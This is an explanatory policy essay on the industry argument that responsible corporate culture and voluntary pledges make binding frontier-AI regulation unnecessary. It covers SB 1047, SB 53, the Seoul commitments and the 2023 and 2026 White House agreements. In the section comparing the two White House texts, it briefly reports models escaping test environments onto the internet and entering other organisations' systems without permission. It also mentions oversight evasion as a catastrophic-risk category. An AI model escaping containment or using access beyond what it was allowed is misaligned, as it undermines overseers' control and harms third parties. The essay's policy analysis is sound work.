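# Responsible corporate culture as an industry argument against binding AI regulation

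## Pledges, internal safety policies and binding rules

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test their models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on what they will do if they find any, and sign public pledges alongside governments. Some of these companies, and the trade groups that represent them, have told legislators that these measures make binding rules unnecessary or premature. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce. Under self-regulation, companies set, apply and check their own standards.

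The dispute has taken place mostly in American state legislatures, especially California's, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. That was still the case in December 2026, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The executive branch had mostly asked for cooperation. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

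### Frontier developers and catastrophic harm

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Because "most capable" is imprecise, SB 53, a California transparency law of September 2025, uses computing power as its threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. These figures come from the statute's text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In practice the law reaches companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. It does not cover a startup that only sells a product built on another company's model.

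The harms at issue are narrower than the public argument about AI might suggest. Biased hiring software, copyright and job losses have their own disputes. The frontier bills concern rare events with many victims. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

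- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is publicly available in a similar form does not count. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm" for similar events and set a damage threshold of $500 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

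In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote in a letter to the California Assembly about SB 1047 that existing systems were in most cases not yet capable of such harms but probably would be in the near future. By November 2026, breaches involving AI agents (systems that act on computers with little supervision) had become a reason for new bills in Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending legislation by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

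### Culture, framework and commitment

Talk of "responsible companies" tends to run together a disposition, a document and a promise.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when no outsider is checking. It shows when an engineer holds up a launch because a test result looks odd and her manager backs her. Outsiders have to infer it from conduct, often after something has gone wrong, or from staff who talk. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at the head of its analysis. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that they did not think special corporate governance structures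 would change this. The signatories are not a random sample of staff, so the letter is better evidence that this doubt exists inside the companies than of how many employees share it.

A safety framework is the document: a developer's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A voluntary commitment is the promise, made in public and carrying no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. (A company that lies about its promise may still fall foul of a general law against deception.)

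A responsible culture, a published safety framework and a pledge to write one do not guarantee one another. Careful staff may work without a published framework, and a company may set aside a detailed framework as a launch date approaches. A company can also promise a framework and then publish a thin one. When an executive cites a published policy as proof of a responsible culture, the policy is some evidence, since writing it takes effort and exposes the company to criticism. How strong that evidence is depends on what the policy contains and whether anyone follows it.

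### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models.

Most of the frameworks share an if-then structure. The developer names a threat, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that threat seriously worse. The developer then tests its models, ideally in a way that draws out everything they can do, since a less thorough test will understate the danger. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer restricts how people can use it and more closely guards its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the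 model without the developer's safeguards. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer stops.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

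The frameworks vary. METR found that all twelve describe limits on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. Every company therefore reserved the right to revise its policy, but a third did not say when they would stop developing a model. These counts cover only written policies, and the companies' actual practice could be better or worse.

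The thresholds themselves are also loose. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly specify how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled. A capability threshold requires someone to judge how much danger a given level of ability poses, and under a voluntary framework the developer makes that judgement.

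### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The most widely shared pledge to publish such frameworks dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later.

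The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Companies commit to identify and manage risks (paragraphs I to V), hold themselves accountable for doing so (VI), and be suitably transparent to outsiders (VII and VIII). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. In paragraph IV, the strongest clause commits a company not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

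The qualifications matter as much as the promises. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Its approach "may evolve" if it explains the change publicly. It may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. The text provides for no regulator and no penalty. A company therefore keeps the promise in paragraph IV if it judges its own model to be below its own threshold, even if an outside expert would disagree.

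Several people who welcomed the Seoul pledge treated it as a step towards law. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. None of the company executives quoted there claimed that the pledge made legislation unnecessary.

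### From no rule to a licence

The options before a legislature fit on one scale, ordered by how much a public authority can compel.

1. No rule. The developer decides alone. In 2026 a Utah bill, HB 286, would have made large developers publish safety plans. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so the plans it proposed remain optional in Utah.
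2. Voluntary pledge. The developer promises and nobody can enforce the promise as such. The Seoul commitments are the plain case.
3. Mandatory disclosure. The developer must tell the public certain facts. Under SB 53, a company that releases a new frontier model has to publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
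4. Required safety plan. The developer must have a written plan and follow it. SB 1047 called this a safety and security protocol, and the plan had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. SB 53 also requires a plan and compliance with it, but largely leaves the standard to the company.
5. Required outside audit. Someone other than the developer must check. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have demanded a certificate from an accredited auditor from 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 set its audits for 2030, to give a young auditing trade time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law asks large developers only to describe how they use third parties.
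6. Licence. The developer needs permission first, as if OpenAI had to obtain a federal permit before releasing its next model. SB 1047 did not go this far, and the committee went out of its way to say so. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go further for a time, by pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

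The scale measures how strongly a commitment binds a company, not how ambitious it is. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reports that six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, each promising an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord's subject matter belongs to the fifth rung, but it is still a pledge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. SB 53 requires less outside checking, but California's Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that ignores it.

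Codification turns an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53, which Wiener wrote, "codifies these voluntary commitments".

Deemed compliance means treating a company as having met a law because it has joined another scheme, which may be voluntary. California's SB 53 contains a narrow version for incident reporting. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that opts in and meets those standards counts as complying. A developer that opts in and then falls short violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance becomes enforceable against developers that choose it. If the substitute standards were weaker, or if failing to meet them carried no penalty, deemed compliance would let companies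 replace a binding rule with a pledge.

Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by national law, can leave a developer with more binding duties or fewer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

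Opponents of a given step towards binding rules often appeal to the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Both sides also invoke regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

### Enforcement before harm and liability after it

Laws on the same rung can still differ over when the state may act. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Halden publishes a safety plan that promises to test whether each new model can help attack power station control systems. In March, with a rival's launch a week away, Halden skips the test and releases its model. In June a criminal gang uses the model to black out a region. Hospital patients die, and the damage comes to $700 million.

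Pre-harm enforcement means penalties or orders for inadequate precautions before any damage occurs. Under such a law, the Attorney General can sue Halden in April, on evidence that it skipped the test, and perhaps force it to withdraw the model before the blackout. Post-harm liability is legal responsibility that arises only after damage occurs, so the state waits until June, when a court can consider whether skipping the test fell short of reasonable care and contributed to the blackout. If the gang never chooses Halden's model, Halden keeps the money it saved by skipping the test and faces no liability.

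Anthropic proposed a version of the second approach for SB 1047 and called it a deterrence model. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, that the state might enforce the wrong ones, and that developers understood their own systems best. The company had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product launch. Under the proposal, the state could still act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or implement its plan, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The state could act against Halden in April because Halden's plan promised the test. If the plan had left out the test, the state would probably have had to wait for the blackout.

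Each approach has a weakness. Early enforcement needs an authority that can tell an adequate test from an inadequate one. Deterrence works only on a company that expects a court to trace the harm to it and that could pay the damages. Google might pay for a $700 million blackout, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt, which limits how much it can lose. SB 53 took neither approach in full. It sets penalties for breaking its duties on plans, disclosure and reporting. It creates no new liability for harms, as Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out, so Halden's victims would have to rely on existing law.

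### Timeline

- July 2023: Leading AI companies agree voluntary safety commitments with the White House.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- September 2026: President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord.

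## The argument and its premises

The letters that companies and trade groups wrote against SB 1047 contain the argument from responsible corporate culture in pieces, mixed with other objections. Put together in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. The leading developers already manage catastrophic risks well.
2. They will go on doing so without compulsion. Their founders and staff believe in it, a disaster would ruin their name and drive away customers, and existing law already makes them pay for harm they cause.
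3. A binding rule would add little safety, and a clumsy one would reduce it.
4. So legislators should not impose one now.

There is evidence for the opening claim. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own safety framework after two and a half years and credited it with concrete results. To meet the framework's standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Within months of the framework's first publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. No American law required any of this. OpenAI likewise describes some of its internal practices as going "beyond current legal requirements". Both accounts are self-assessments, though Anthropic's is more credible than most because it also lists what failed.

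### What would have to be true

The argument requires companies to manage risk well enough for events in which a single failure could kill thousands of people, and it requires someone to be able to tell whether they do. Anthropic's review casts doubt on whether anyone can. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests cannot show that the risk is high either, and by the time a longer laboratory trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but even a conscientious developer cannot be sure it is managing a danger it cannot measure.

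The claim that developers will stay careful is a prediction. For the argument to work, it has to be true of every developer whose model could cause the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, for as long as no binding rule exists, even when developers have the most to lose by being careful.

The claim that a rule would add little depends on which rule is meant, so nobody can settle it for "regulation" in general. A duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to pass an outside audit have different costs and catch different failures. The claim also depends on the two before it, because a rule has something to add if current practice is poor, or good but likely to decay.

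Even if all this is true, the conclusion follows only if waiting does little harm. In September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a business coalition, told Governor Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent" (CalChamber 2024). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024) had written to him that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away. It thought prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, once the industry knew which precautions worked. On that estimate, the case against regulating now would end in 2026 or 2027.

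### Four versions of the argument

The strongest version of the argument is that pledges can replace law. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a one-sided briefing for Assembly members before their vote, came close to it. The coalition wrote that no amendment could repair SB 1047, and it offered its members' signatures on the White House voluntary commitments as part of a national alternative. But CalChamber did not fully hold this position, since it said in its September letter that it would support a California executive order or bill the following year. Because a pledge carries no penalty, this version depends on the forecast more than any other.

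OpenAI has since rejected this argument. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that industry standards should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them. He attributed OpenAI's new support for some California bills to a recent jump in capabilities. That is a reason to regulate now, but it leaves open whether voluntary commitments were enough in 2024.

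A more modest version of the argument is that law duplicates what companies already do. OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that the federal voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". In March 2024 CalChamber predicted that the bill would burden developers "without commensurate gains in safety", and it saw no need to duplicate federal work. In the same letter it called the bill more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law to date. A bill can both duplicate existing practice and add new requirements, but opponents need a different argument against the new requirements.

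Companies and trade groups often also argue that law would damage good practice. In July 2024 Anthropic compared safety plans to "wet clay" and warned that rigid rules could lock the industry into poor methods for years. It thought the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident would distract the people handling it, and asked for 15 days. CalChamber pointed out that the March text required developers to rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model, although they can't test a model until they have trained it. CTA (2024), a joint letter from the Consumer Technology Association and another trade group, warned that the bill would restrict red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and send users to less safe foreign models.

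None of these points depends on trusting companies' character. In the same letter that used the wet clay metaphor, Anthropic wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Legislators can also answer such objections by amending the bill. They adopted many of Anthropic's changes, and by August Anthropic believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

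The last version of the argument accepts that a state may regulate AI, but asks it to accept membership of another scheme as compliance. In an August 2025 letter, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant once it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. He had a good reason for preferring federal testers, who can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. The weakness is that signing alone would count as compliance, even if the company later stopped keeping its commitments. California would have given up its own power to respond and would have to rely on the EU or the federal government to act. SB 53's deemed-compliance clause for incident reports avoids this problem because California can still act against a developer that stops keeping its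 commitments.

### Objections that do not depend on culture

Most of these letters also contain arguments that do not depend on companies being responsible. An argument belongs in this group if it would be just as strong if every AI company were reckless.

- *A patchwork of state laws.* OpenAI's 2024 letter rests mainly on this. The company argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It is an argument for a federal law, and OpenAI said it wanted one.
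- *Competition with China.* Lehane argued in 2025 that Chinese companies would ignore state law and gain from the burden on their American rivals.
- *Open models.* These are models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Meta's Rob Sherman complained in June 2024 of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported.
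- *Start-ups and investment.* CalChamber feared that small companies would lose access to the newest models, on which they build their products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment.

A legislator who distrusts the companies can still accept any of these arguments, and proof that a company broke a pledge does not refute them. The companies have also come to rely on them more. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to asking for the policies they said they needed to grow and beat China.

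The two kinds of argument sometimes blend. CTA objected to putting the onus on "well-intentioned developers" instead of on the people who misuse their models. The objection is about who should be liable, but by calling the developers "well-intentioned", CTA also assumes they have good character.

### A careful developer beside a careless rival

Suppose two companies, Aldwick and Brant, each finish a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Aldwick holds its model back for four months to build safeguards, while Brant releases its own within a week. Anyone who wants to make the pathogen can now use Brant's model, so Aldwick's delay only prevents misuse of Aldwick's own model. Aldwick also loses customers, and at its next launch someone will ask whether a four-month delay is necessary.

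Two leading developers address this problem in their own policies. In April 2025, OpenAI described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* how it might respond if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It "may adjust" its requirements, but would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025). It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective" than its rival's, which would require little if the rival had almost none.

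Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a framework that had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

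These passages suited the companies by loosening their own obligations, and Anthropic noted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. They still damage the forecast, because they show conviction pushing a company in the same direction as money, when one would expect it to hold the company back. Anthropic, a sincerely worried developer, concluded that it should keep going *because* it was worried, since a pause would leave the frontier to people who care less. If that is right, even strong conviction does not reliably produce restraint.

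A rule that binds both companies removes Aldwick's reason to hurry. Senator Wiener's office defended SB 53 partly on this ground, as a way "to establish a level playing field". But this works only where the law applies. If Brant is in Shenzhen and publishes its weights, a California statute slows Aldwick but not Brant, and Lehane's point about China is a strong one in that case.

### A careful developer that changes

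Even without Brant, Aldwick could change. Its chief executive might resign, or a funding round might collapse with eight months of cash left. The text of its safety framework would stay the same, but different people would apply it, or the same people would apply it under more strain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company's leadership the power to approve or reject its safety group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. How careful such an arrangement is depends largely on who holds those posts.

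OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It is not obvious whether this will make the companies more or less cautious, because new shareholders will want growth but would also lose money in a catastrophe.

A company can also change its mind with the same people in charge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, still under Dario Amodei, dropped its pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. There was a respectable case for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a perverse incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger costly measures or a pause, so Anthropic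 had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The new policy may well be better, but Anthropic decided that for itself, as it did with every other revision in the nine versions it issued between September 2023 and July 2026.

Laws also change, and a new governor can decline to enforce one, but a developer cannot amend a statute on its own in the week before a launch.

### Reputation, courts, insurers and staff

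Defenders of the forecast can reply that character is not the only thing keeping Aldwick careful.

Concern for reputation can outlast a chief executive, since the next one inherits the brand and has reason to protect it. It can also spread good habits, and the speed with which other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did is some evidence of that. But a company's reputation suffers only for what people can see. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their plans, and it called public disapproval a "very soft incentive". Customers also have limited reason to object, because the victims are mostly other people. A bank that buys a coding assistant loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Concern for reputation also does little to restrain Brant if Brant never had a good one.

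Tort law, under which victims sue for harm, does bind Brant, at least where American courts can reach it, and it binds Aldwick whoever runs the company. But tort law is also compulsion, so anyone who relies on it has conceded that culture alone is not enough. The two sides also disagree about whether it applies to developers when someone else misuses a model. CalChamber compared a developer to an engine maker, whom nobody would hold liable for every dangerous car built with the engine. Anthropic agreed that a laptop maker should not answer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. It wanted SB 1047 to clarify that developers may share responsibility. CalChamber opposed this and said that existing law already holds "bad actors" accountable, meaning the people who misuse models. A trade group can reasonably argue that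 developers should not be liable, but it cannot then cite their liability as a reason to expect them to behave responsibly.

An insurer could improve on a court by demanding precautions before it sells a policy and charging more if they lapse. But a developer that doubts the danger will not buy insurance unless it is required to, and insurers have no past catastrophes of this kind to base a price on. Anthropic mentioned insurance in August 2024 only as something the state might regulate to create harder incentives.

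Staff are probably the best safeguard against a change at the top, since engineers are hard to replace and most of them will stay through a bad quarter. But they must be able to speak, and Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that industry insiders felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help, but that is also a binding rule. Staff can resign instead. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. A resignation like that warns the public, but it leaves one fewer worried person inside the company and has no effect on a rival that hires people who are not worried.

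### The best company and the rest

Companies that speak to legislators about their safety practices tend to be those with practices worth describing. The best developer's practices are a poor guide to the industry's catastrophic risk, which can come mostly from the least careful company. In an invented example, four developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is about 5.4% a year. If the four careful companies halve their own risk, the total falls only to 5.2%. If the fifth instead becomes as careful as the other four were originally, the total falls to 0.5%.

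So a legislator could believe everything Anthropic says about itself and still want a law. Wiener seems to have been in roughly this position. In a statement quoted in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he praised the company as a "steadfast champion" of safe innovation while asking the legislature to pass SB 53. He said it can be hard to tell what position many other AI companies will take on safety. Anthropic had made a similar point a year earlier, when it told Newsom that some developers still had no safety plan and that others had been vague about theirs.

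## Voluntary agreements with the White House, 2023 and 2026

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the White House commitments that CalChamber later offered as part of an alternative to SB 1047. An analyst at the think tank CNAS (2023) considered the list meaningful despite its shortness, because it included most of the organisations able to build the most advanced models. In 2026 a different president, who opposed new federal legislation on AI, made a second agreement with six companies.

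### The commitments of July 2023

The companies made eight commitments under three heads. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

- *Safety.* Companies would (1) red-team major new models, using outside experts as well as their own staff, for dangers such as weapons development, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself, and (2) share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
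- *Security.* They would (3) guard unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal staff, and (4) reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
- *Trust.* They would (5) develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, (6) publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests and limitations, (7) prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and (8) build advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

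Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report on a new model much more easily than whether it has "prioritised" research on bias. The commitments also included applying AI to cancer, which companies needed little persuasion to do. Some commitments involved outside oversight, but they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as Fortune (2023) reported.

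Where the commitments referred to particular models, they also applied only to generative models more powerful overall than every model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. OpenAI therefore did not promise to red-team GPT-4. The promises to red-team and to publish reports covered only public releases, so a company could build a more powerful model and use it only internally without red-teaming it or publishing a report on it.

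Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Most of them were not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose model, and the original scope would have excluded many of their products. The second version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any generative model more powerful than the company's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

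Both versions state that the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" take effect. In its introduction to the July text, the Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a "bridge to government action." The 2023 commitments are therefore awkward to cite as a substitute for law. Still, the companies did not promise to support any particular bill, so a signatory could oppose SB 1047 without breaking its word, especially if it wanted federal regulation.

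### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, weeks after OpenAI had declared voluntary commitments insufficient, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and some commentators call the accord by its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

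Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that the model itself will break into other systems.
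2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The one-page text names no auditors and contains no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It originally had no deadlines either. On legislation, the signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, whereas the government had presented the 2023 agreement as the beginning of binding regulation.

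### What changed between the two texts

The accord is stronger on internal use because its controls apply during training, so they cover models that a company has not yet released and may never release. That matters because several of the incidents before the signing happened in testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

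In 2023 companies promised to have outside experts attack the model and look for dangerous abilities (red teaming), while in 2026 they promised to have an outside auditor assess whether the company's controls operate as intended. An audit can reveal that a company has stopped following its own procedures, which a red team might miss. But a control can operate as intended and still be weak. If a company intends to screen only one request in a hundred for signs of weapons development, an auditor could confirm that the control works as intended.

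The journalist David Sanger (2026) credited the accord with a further advance, a promise to embed outside experts in the development process and give them the power to blow the whistle. Other accounts of the text mention only an auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls. A company could probably satisfy that wording with periodic visits.

The 2026 accord is weaker than the 2023 agreement on openness. Its reports go to the board, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. It also has no counterpart to the 2023 promises on protecting model weights, paying outsiders to find flaws and labelling AI-generated content. The 2023 agreement therefore gave outsiders more evidence for judging whether a developer is careful, though the 2026 accord may do more to change what happens inside the company.

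### How a pledge can acquire legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can also break the law if it misleads people about what it has done. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices.

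Suppose that Halden, the invented developer whose model blacked out a region, had signed the accord and told business customers that an independent auditor checks its controls. If Halden never hired an auditor, the claim is false, and the FTC has a fairly simple case. If it hired a friendly firm to spend a week on one minor control, the claim is literally true, and the FTC would have to show that customers took it to mean more. If Halden only promised "robust" controls, the FTC would have difficulty proving that any particular set of controls fell short. And if Halden publicly withdrew from the accord before dropping its auditor, it might have deceived nobody. The law on deception requires a company to be honest about its precautions but doesn't require it to take any.

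Securities law similarly protects investors against materially false statements, and this protection becomes more important as developers sell shares to the public. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In a negligence case, a victim's lawyer could also cite the accord as evidence of the precautions that leading companies thought reasonable, although a court would not have to adopt it as the legal standard.

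These routes depend on someone bringing a case. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expected it to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. Such an investigation could reveal whether public claims about safety matched internal practice, but opening one does not show that any of those claims were false.

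The signatories' regular meetings to set standards might also raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs had already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow the pace of AI development. A statute that required the same precautions of everyone would reduce the companies' need to agree on them privately.

### Federal action against state AI laws

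A pledge to the president does not displace state law, so signatories covered by SB 53 must still obey it. But Congress and the Trump administration have tried to remove or weaken such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may make states less willing to pass them.

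The moratorium would have removed state rules without imposing federal safety duties on frontier developers. The 2026 proposals offered more in return. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

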